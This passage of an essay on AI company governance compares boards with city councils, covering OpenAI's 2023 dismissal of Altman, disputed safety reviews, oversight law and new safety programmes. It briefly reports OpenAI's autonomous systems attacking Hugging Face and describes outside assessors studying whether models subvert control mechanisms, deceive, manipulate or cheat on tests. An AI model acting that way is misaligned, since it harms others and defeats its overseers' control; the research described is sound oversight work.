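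Toner had an obvious reason to blame somebody else, but her point is fair. Each employee's choice depended on what the others would do. A researcher had little reason to leave if most colleagues were expected to stay, but would be foolish to stay if most were expected to leave, since the company would have few staff and its shares would be worthless. A small change at the start can have a large effect in that situation. If Murati had told the staff on the first afternoon that she had raised many of the concerns herself, they might never have come to expect a mass departure.

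Explaining the dismissal better would not have been enough by itself, though. Murati and Sutskever already knew the case against Altman, and both ended up signing the letter. In texts that Field describes, Murati told Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, but also that she hoped Microsoft's Satya Nadella could help undo the decision. Sutskever testified that he had not wanted the company destroyed. They changed sides, or never took one, because they could see the damage the dismissal was about to do.

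The directors also could not have prepared openly. If they had warned Microsoft or consulted widely among the staff, Altman would probably have heard, and he was far better placed than they were to win over employees and investors. McCauley testified that after the dismissal the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning staff about an "evil coup". Nadella testified that he had not demanded Altman's return, and that Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI while planning to hire its staff if necessary. Even if he is right, those plans made the employees' threat believable, and Microsoft would have had the same commercial reason to make them if the directors had given it a week's notice.

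The OpenAI directors probably did lose their best chance by handling the dismissal clumsily. But when a city council dismisses its manager clumsily, the manager still goes. Kansas City had ten permanent and interim managers between 1959 and 1963. Its council is unlikely to have planned well for all of them, yet staff threats to leave never brought a manager back. OpenAI's board needed near-perfect preparation to make an ordinary legal power work. It would be unwise to design safety oversight that depends on part-time directors preparing that well.

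Fried and Reiter think the fault lay in giving the power to directors who answered to nobody with money at risk, not in the preparation or the cost. They think the dismissal backfired because Altman stayed while Sutskever, Murati and most of the directors eventually left, which may have made OpenAI less safe. They compare the case with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors wanted to stop sales in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Its parent company, Unilever, responded by selling the local business to the Israeli licensee, who can now sell the ice cream there indefinitely.

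Fried and Reiter give good evidence that mission-minded directors can provoke a damaging reaction, but weaker evidence that ordinary directors would be better for safety. They are probably right to doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused either crisis, but at OpenAI this may only mean that such directors would not have dismissed Altman. Murati and Sutskever also left months later, and nobody knows whether they would have stayed if the board had never acted.

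According to Fortune, Fried also argues that the 2025 restructuring does not solve the underlying problem. The new agreements changed who appoints OpenAI's directors and what they must consider, but did nothing to prevent staff from leaving with a dismissed chief executive.

### Tallarita's case for public regulation

Two weeks after Altman's return, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023) offered companies five lessons in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* and warned that corporate governance cannot deal with the risk of an AI catastrophe.

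Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, lists several demanding lessons. A company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. It should expect the profit motive to weaken even clever governance structures over time, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Independent directors also need a positive reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. Where possible, the company should make safety profitable. It should also choose directors who see AI's risks differently from the people developing it, since the board that dismissed Altman had many AI experts and the next one had more conventional business people.

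Tallarita doubts that even all of this would be enough. Matteo Gatti sets out the reasons in his review of the article for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. A company can bind itself to put safety before profit, but other companies can hire its people and use their knowledge "free from these constraints". Microsoft nearly acquired most of what made OpenAI valuable without paying OpenAI's shareholders. Even if a company could close every loophole, it would struggle to raise money because investors would prefer competitors that left more room for profit. Tallarita also questions whether a board's right to make the final decision is worth much if nobody can control an AI system or turn it off. He therefore wants governments to impose legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

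His argument about hiring is the most persuasive, and it shows what a law could do that a board can't. If the law had required every AI developer to complete the same safety tests, OpenAI's employees would have found the same requirement at Microsoft. A law can also punish an executive without removing them. In the earlier example, the executive stood to gain $10 million from a shortened test, and a costly dismissal made q almost zero. Suppose a regulator had a one-in-five chance of discovering the breach and could impose a penalty that the executive would pay $60 million to avoid, perhaps because it included prison. That would add $12 million to the executive's expected loss, which would outweigh the gain even if the board did nothing.

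A government may also hesitate to punish a company it depends on for economic growth or military technology, much as a board hesitates to dismiss a founder. Companies can also move, or threaten to, though moving a whole company to another country is harder than moving its researchers across San Francisco. Tallarita's point about an AI system that nobody can turn off applies to government officials as well as directors, since a regulator couldn't turn it off either. This is a reason to act before such a system exists, but it doesn't by itself show that a government must be the one to act.

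Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for legal scholars, calls the 2023 dismissal the first stress test of OpenAI's structure and concludes that governance mechanisms can restrain the profit motive only to a limited extent. That is fair, but the power to dismiss still gives a board some control. A board can act on a loss of trust without proving in court that anyone broke a law, and OpenAI's directors went from signature to dismissal in a day. A regulator would usually need a specific breach, evidence for it and time for an appeal. Regulation and the power to dismiss could also reinforce each other. If the law held directors responsible for tolerating a chief executive who evaded safety tests, keeping that person would carry risks too, and employees and investors would have less reason to expect the board to back down.

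## What the board learns, and from whom

Directors can enforce a safety policy only if they find out when somebody breaks it. Childs skipped this step in his fire-prevention story. Real councils have many sources of information besides the manager. An AI company's directors have far fewer, and most of what they hear comes through the chief executive.

### How a council hears about its manager

A city usually has to post the agenda of a council meeting in advance, and residents can read the staff reports and dispute them in person. Under public records laws, anyone can ask for most city documents, and officials who refuse may have to defend the refusal in court. Reporters rely on both the meetings and the records. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) found that local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closed, apparently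 because lenders charge more when governments get less scrutiny.

Residents complain to council members when their rubbish goes uncollected. Outside accountants check the city's books. The council can also investigate for itself, because the non-interference rule in the National Civic League's model charter makes an exception for inquiries. It can make the fire chief testify under oath, for example.

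Bell had most of these safeguards and still missed Rizzo's pay for years. The safeguards also work best for problems that residents can see. In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River while a state-appointed emergency manager held the council's powers. Residents soon complained about the water's colour and smell, but they couldn't see or taste the lead in it, and officials told them it was safe. In September 2015 a Virginia Tech team's tests of tap water, and the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha's analysis of children's blood tests, showed that the water was poisoning people. The city changed its supply the next month.

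Dangerous abilities in an AI model are harder to notice than uncollected rubbish. Like lead in drinking water, they usually have to be tested for. The researchers in Flint could take samples from any kitchen tap, but nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission.

### What reaches the directors

Directors typically receive a packet of documents before each meeting and hear presentations during it. Management writes the documents, and the chief executive strongly influences the agenda and which employees attend.

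| What a council has | Nearest equivalent for an AI company's board |
|---|---|
| Public meetings, where residents can contradict the staff | Private meetings, with papers from management |
| Public records requests | Each director's own right to see company records |
| Local reporters with legal rights to documents | Reporters who depend on leaks |
| Residents' complaints | Users' complaints, and employees willing to go around their managers |
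| A yearly outside audit of the accounts | The same for the accounts; audits of safety are only beginning |

Directors are better placed than council members in one respect, because Delaware law lets a director inspect any company record for a purpose reasonably related to the job. But to use this right, a director has to know or guess that a revealing document exists. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Part-time directors could hardly work without that protection, but it makes believing management the legally safer choice.

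If a company lists its shares on an American exchange, the independent directors on its audit committee must hire and oversee the outside auditor and give employees a confidential way to report accounting problems. Congress imposed these rules in 2002, after executives at Enron and WorldCom had hidden the state of their companies' finances. No federal law gives directors a similar way to learn about a dangerous model without relying on management.

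### Three safety reviews at OpenAI

Before the 2023 dismissal, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the deployment safety board, that was supposed to review new models before release. Three episodes concern what Altman or Microsoft told people about such reviews. Two are known mainly from press reports, and the third is known mainly from sworn testimony.

The press reports include an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. The investigation draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Neither Sutskever nor Amodei is a neutral witness, because Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and Amodei runs a competitor.

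According to *The New Yorker*, Altman assured the directors in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved various features planned for GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, including one that let customers train the model further for their own purposes. Keach Hagey had reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman claimed approval for three changes and Toner found approval for only one. The two accounts may share sources.

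Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that an outside review had found the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety. His reply did not address whether the approvals existed. Altman said under oath that he and the board had misunderstood each other, which could explain the error. An executive might hear that a panel had considered several features and assume it had approved them all. Either way, Toner discovered the error only because she asked for the approvals themselves, which any director can do.

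In the second episode, in 2022, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the joint panel had cleared it, and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley heard about this informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first told *The New York Times* that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

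Altman may not have known about the test when the directors met, since Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders were not told at the time. If he knew, he kept something important from the board. If he didn't, OpenAI had no reliable way of telling even its chief executive that its largest partner had skipped a safety review, and a more candid chief executive would not fix that. Either way, a director found out because somebody happened to tell her. A company that copied the cities' non-interference rule without its exception for inquiries would discourage such conversations.

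In the third episode, Murati says Altman wrongly told her that the lawyers had let a model skip its safety review. Harrison Dupré reports that when Murati was asked under oath whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no". Musk's lawyer identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Hagey reported earlier that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said this. Altman has made a general denial that he tried to deceive the board, but it does not establish what he told Murati about this review.

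The episode is more worrying for a board because Murati was an executive, not a director. If she had believed Altman, she might have told the directors in good faith that the lawyers had waived the review. Questioning her closely would not have helped, because she would have believed what she was saying. The directors would have needed the lawyers' advice in writing, or a lawyer in the room.

### "We had real doubts"

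McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018. She testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about the company's nonprofit structure, which she thought could resist pressure from investors. But the structure only worked if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. The Mendocino Voice reports that by 2023 she increasingly doubted that the board was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for safety to rise. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

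She had voted to dismiss Altman, so she had a reason to defend the decision. Still, Murati and Sutskever made similar complaints under oath, and both had signed the letter asking for his return.

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom they paid $1,500 an hour. They asked him to assume that their version of events was true. He said that, if it was, the board could not accept incomplete information from its chief executive, or the release of a model without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and Schizer answered that he did not need to.

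Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous. A company could skip the safety review for ten models in a row and still have about a 90% chance of releasing nothing dangerous. A board that judged skipping reviews by its results would probably see ten successful launches.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware's courts require directors to try to stay informed. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after government investigations into illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about the company's compliance with the law. The Delaware Supreme Court later said that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then deliberately ignore it.

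For years hardly any such claims succeeded, and the *Caremark* judge had called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders more hope. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received positive tests for the bacteria over several years, but the minutes showed no sign that the board had heard about them. The board had no committee on food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court held that this wasn't enough for a company whose only product was ice cream, and let the case go ahead.

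Two years later, a judge allowed a similar case to proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. Managers decided what to tell the board, and employees had no established way to bring safety complaints to the directors. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsman's office for employees' concerns.

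Safety is as central to an AI company as it is to an aircraft manufacturer, so a board that never discussed it would be taking a legal risk. But directors who form a safety committee, put safety on the agenda and receive regular reports will probably win a lawsuit over their oversight, even if management writes all the reports. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee. A court would ask whether its members had acted in bad faith, which is much harder to prove than a mistaken belief.

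Even a strong claim faces other obstacles. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, usually after the harm, and people injured by the product can't bring them unless they own shares. Since a 2025 change to Delaware law, the documents shareholders can demand before suing are mostly limited to formal records such as minutes and board papers, which won't include a warning given in conversation. Courts are also reluctant to hold directors responsible for dangers that don't involve breaking the law. In 2022, a judge dismissed a claim over the SolarWinds cyberattack partly for that reason.

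In a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, the judge held that officers, as well as directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs upward. An executive who hides a skipped safety review from the board could therefore face a claim, but only if someone found out.

### What a second source adds

Suppose a safety researcher's warning has to pass through a team leader, the head of safety and the chief executive before it reaches the board. If each of those three passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, about half reach the board (0.8³ = 51%). If an outside assessor also finds 40% of the same problems and reports them directly to the board, the board misses a problem only when both routes fail, so it learns of about 71% of them (1 − 0.49 × 0.6).

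This assumes that the two routes fail independently. If management decides which records the assessor may see, it can keep the same problem out of both its own reports and the assessor's. The board learns nothing more from an assessor who finds only what management would have reported anyway.

Better information also can't make up for a threat of dismissal that nobody believes. The executive in the earlier example stood to gain $10 million from cutting a test short. If a dismissal costs the company $200 million, raising the chance of discovery from one half to 71% increases the executive's expected loss from $17 million to about $23 million. If a dismissal costs the company $1 billion, the executive's expected loss is below $500,000 even at the higher chance of discovery. A well-informed board would then have to use its other powers, such as the power to order the test.

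Since the start of 2026, AI companies, California and the White House have each created new sources of information about safety. Their value to directors depends largely on how far management can filter the information.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let staff from four outside organisations work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

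Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Transluce has six weeks to check whether OpenAI's own tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's work is especially useful to a board because directors who see only management's test results cannot tell how much the tests miss.

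Critics think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be free to talk to employees. None of the groups has access to the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must bring in the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee in the same position as the person who told McCauley about India would need to be on the approved list or accept that management would hear about the approach.

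OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally.

Apollo had asked for more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, argued that external evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Tests on a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development, and many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Two months later, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo accepted "scoped rules of access" and in return secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters because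 outsiders might otherwise take the presence of six assessors as proof that somebody had checked everything.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September promise. That seems a fair verdict on a first attempt, but because the programme is voluntary, OpenAI could tighten its limits after an embarrassing report.

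The assessors' findings can reach directors without passing through management, mainly by publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent insights to both the company and the public. But OpenAI's protocols provide for a disclosure period before publication, so directors who waited for the public version might not read it until after the decision it should have influenced. The Safety and Security Committee could avoid this delay by meeting the assessors regularly without executives present. It would also hear about access requests the company had refused.

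### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for companies of this size.

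The company sends these reports to the state, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. They may make management more careful, but they don't give directors an independent view.

The act's whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act to the authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share the report with that person.

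So the law entitles directors to hear what safety staff have reported, whether or not the chief executive wants them to. But management still runs the channel, and a quarterly report could arrive three months after an employee warned about a rushed test. The law also doesn't protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

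SB 53 may also make the directors' own duty easier to enforce. A company that skips a review required by its published framework now breaks a California law, where previously it might only have broken a promise. Directors who knew and did nothing would come closer to the kind of failure that Delaware courts punish. No court has decided this yet, and a company can reduce the risk by writing a vaguer framework.

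### The White House deadlines

On paper, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives directors their most direct source of information. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems. If the companies follow this plan, an auditor's findings will go to directors without the chief executive's approval.

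In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the 31st, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim to" have the independent committee meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The order is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The committees could therefore hold their first meetings on time without an audit to discuss.

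The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also leaves out the terms that would make an audit credible. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments, so it would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Under the accord, a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, ask it to examine only the ones that work, and present the favourable report to its directors.

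The committees' independence is just as uncertain. Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who sits on Meta's board, and OpenAI's board judges its own members' independence. The new committees could meet the auditor with no executives in the room, as listed companies' audit committees already do. Directors could then ask the auditor which systems it had been refused access to, and who had refused.

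## Who appoints, directs and protects safety staff

When a director or outside auditor asks a company's safety staff about their concerns, how frankly they answer depends partly on who hired them and who can dismiss them. In a council–manager city, the manager hires and can dismiss most employees, and the charter forbids the council to interfere. But cities make exceptions for a few officials who check the manager's work. Some safety staff at AI companies similarly check management's work, but they usually have no more job protection than their colleagues.

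### The non-interference rule

The National Civic League's *Model City Charter*, a template for cities writing their own, contains a typical non-interference rule. Neither the council nor its members may control or demand the appointment or removal of anyone whom the manager or the manager's subordinates can appoint. Council members must also deal with the manager's staff "solely through the city manager", and may not give them orders in public or in private. A member who breaks the rule forfeits their seat. The charter of Fort Worth, Texas, has a very similar rule under the heading *Council, Committees Not to Interfere with Appointments, Removals, Etc*.

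The rule protects a building inspector, for example, from a council member who calls about a friend's permit. It also protects Childs's chain of responsibility, because a council can't fairly blame its manager for a department's failures if nine council members have each been directing it.

The rule restricts orders much more than questions. The National Civic League dropped the broader wording of earlier editions, which it came to consider "too rigid and unrealistic". The council may now discuss appointments freely with the manager, and its members may ask department heads for information they need. The charter gives the council the power to compel testimony but deliberately denies it to the manager.

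### The same rule in an AI company

A company could sensibly adopt part of this rule. A director who wants a model released before a share sale shouldn't be able to call the testing team and ask for a quick result, and a director who fears AI shouldn't be able to order the team to fail a model.

A strict version of the council–manager rule, under which directors could speak to staff only through the chief executive, would cut the board off from the people who know most about the risks. In 2023, OpenAI's directors got much of their evidence against Sam Altman from Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, two executives who worked under him. If they had needed his permission to speak to the board, the directors might never have heard that evidence.

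A company can have the strict version without writing it down. If employees believe that talking to a director will damage their careers, they will go through their managers. Directors often won't know what to ask about, so staff need to be able to start the conversation.

A better rule for a company would forbid individual directors from giving safety staff orders or pressing them for a particular result. It would let any director ask safety staff any question, and let any member of the safety staff approach the board without telling management.

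### Officers the manager cannot dismiss

Many councils appoint a few officials besides the manager. Fort Worth's council appoints the city attorney, the city auditor and the city secretary, who acts as clerk. Practice varies, and the model charter lets either the council or the manager appoint the clerk. The attorney, auditor and clerk have jobs that could bring them into conflict with the manager, and each has a rough equivalent in an AI company.

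| Officer | What the officer does in a city | Similar work in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Checks how departments spend money and whether their programmes work | Checking the safety tests and whether staff followed the framework |
| Attorney | Advises the council and the manager on what the law allows | Advising whether a release would break the law or the framework |
| Clerk | Keeps the official record of what the council decided | Keeping the record of which models and features passed review |

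A clerk who kept records and answered to the board could have quickly settled the approval questions behind two of the disputes at OpenAI. Helen Toner had to ask for documents to find out which features of GPT-4 a safety panel had cleared, and Murati had to check with the company's top lawyer whether a model could skip review.

In San José, California, the council appoints an Independent Police Auditor, who reviews how the police department investigates complaints against its officers. The auditor serves a four-year term, and removing one early takes ten of the council's eleven votes. The police department itself reports to the city manager.

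An AI company could divide its safety work between the chief executive and the board. Engineers who build safeguards need to work closely with the people who train and sell the models, so they belong under the chief executive, as police officers belong under the city manager. A smaller group that decides whether the safeguards are good enough could answer to the board, so that the people who built a safeguard would no longer make the final judgment on whether it works.

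An independent auditor can criticise a department without having to run it, and may ask for more tests than the results justify. Having an independent auditor also doesn't help if the board, like Bell's council, would rather not know about problems.

### Caputo's proposal

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) makes a similar proposal but bases it on the federal agencies that Congress has partly insulated from the president. It examines OpenAI's rules at the time, under which a Preparedness team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The group decided whether to pass a case on and what safeguards to recommend. Company leadership then made a decision, which the board could reverse.

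The advisory group was the weak point because the board relied on it to advise when to overrule the chief executive, who appointed its members and chair after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and the rules did not protect members of either the group or the team from removal. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

Caputo suggested that the board should have to ratify appointments to the group, and that members of both bodies should be protected from removal. The company should also set aside funding for their work that doesn't depend on the company's growth, so that they can oppose the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods. The Federal Reserve has similar protections. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on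 government securities.

Caputo concedes that this would slow companies down. Safety teams could obstruct executives, and money spent on safety can't go towards the benefits of AI. American courts have used similar arguments against independent agencies, but he thinks they are weaker when applied to companies, where the profit motive and the public good can conflict. He also thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

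OpenAI has kept the order of decisions that he criticised. In a May 2024 safety update, OpenAI (2024) said that the advisory group makes recommendations, company leadership makes the final decisions and the board oversees them. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 but kept this order, with the board's Safety and Security Committee as overseer. The rewrite did not protect the group's members from removal.

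Separate funding would probably achieve less than Caputo hoped. A $500 million fund that spent 5% a year could pay about 25 researchers $1 million each. But those researchers would still need the company's computers and unreleased models, and management could delay access to both. If they also held company shares, delaying a release could cost them more than losing their salary.

His other remedies need somebody to enforce them. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, one of his examples, have had protection from removal since 1914. President Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025 without claiming they had done anything wrong. That September the Supreme Court let one of the dismissals take effect before deciding whether it was lawful. A similar promise would protect a company's safety staff only if a board, a court or a regulator was willing to make the chief executive keep it.

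### What companies promise in their frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, looked for commitments of this kind in the safety frameworks of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

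The median score for governance, which included board oversight, audit and who makes decisions, was 20%. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also left unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it, so a reader could not tell what power the board had.

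The scores rate companies' written frameworks, so they may not reflect practice. A company could have an excellent risk officer without mentioning the post in its framework, or describe an impressive post and ignore the person who holds it. The reviewers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that their scoring involved judgment. The benchmark is also demanding, because nuclear power and aviation developed their practices over decades.

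Low governance scores are harder to excuse than low risk analysis scores, because any company can appoint a risk officer and write down whom that person reports to, while nobody yet knows how to measure some risks well. A company that matched the best score among the twelve companies on each criterion would get 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

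Anthropic has rewritten its framework since the review but kept the post that scored well. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July makes a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, checks that safety work has enough resources and interprets the policy when its meaning is disputed.

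The officer and the chief executive also jointly approve the report on model risks that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with the report and other staff's comments. This gives directors some protection against a filtered account, because they can see where employees disagreed.

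The board and the trust usually hear about the decision after the officer and the chief executive have made it. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what the company calls marginal risk, meaning the danger its models add to what other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. The requirement is sensible, because a company could justify almost anything by saying that its competitors are already doing it. But it gives an executive who wants to avoid a vote a reason to argue that the risk is low in absolute terms.

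The policy's governance section does not specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them, and the rules for risk reports do not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the joint approval does little to constrain the chief executive in a serious dispute. A city's charter would cover both matters.

The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders. A chief executive would find a co-founder hard to push aside, especially at Anthropic, where the founders vote together. But a co-founder also has a fortune in the company's shares, and Kaplan was its chief science officer when he took the post in 2024. Like a city auditor who also ran one of the city's largest departments, a co-founder in that position would have plenty of authority but not much independence.

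Anthropic's rules for other staff are more detailed. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that the company thinks poses a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

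### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team?

OpenAI reorganised its safety work in the summer of 2026, around the time its models attacked Hugging Face. On 11 July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president.

The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Constantin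 (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report, and admits that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating it.

The date is also uncertain. The *Financial Times* places the change weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but a page by campaigners places it before the attack. The campaigners may have meant the merger reported on 11 July, though that is a guess.

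Both sides agree that different people now lead the work on different dangers, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin worries that no single team considers all the dangers together any more. Specialists in biology and hacking could each underestimate a model that is fairly good at both and more dangerous because it can combine them. Jain could put the findings together, but then the board's view of catastrophic risk would depend heavily on one person. If she reports to an executive who also runs research, that executive will have to choose between her warnings and the research schedule.

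Under the model charter, a city manager could not make a change like this alone. Creating, altering or abolishing a department requires an ordinance, which the council can pass only after publishing the proposal and holding a public hearing at least seven days later. The ordinance normally takes effect 30 days after the vote. Residents would therefore have more than a month's notice from the city itself before it broke up its fire department.

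An AI company's board could adopt a private version of this rule. Management would have to get the directors' approval before it closed, merged or divided a team that assesses catastrophic risks, and explain who would take over each part of the team's work. The directors might well approve most reorganisations, but they would know about them beforehand.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

About six weeks after that dispute, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

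OpenAI said an investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the employees' side. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but would not put that in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

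In a joint letter, the three denied telling a news site about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's latest model. They said that dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end or severely limit METR's work. The next month, OpenAI accepted METR as one of its four embedded assessors, but on the restricted terms that critics complained about.

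Outsiders can't tell who is right. Reading an executive's email without permission would be a good reason to dismiss somebody, and safety staff should have to follow confidentiality rules. But a company that wanted to get rid of an awkward investigator could give the same explanation. If the company had to give a board committee written reasons and get its approval before dismissing anyone investigating a safety incident, employees would have less cause to suspect a pretext, which would also benefit the company whenever its reasons were good.

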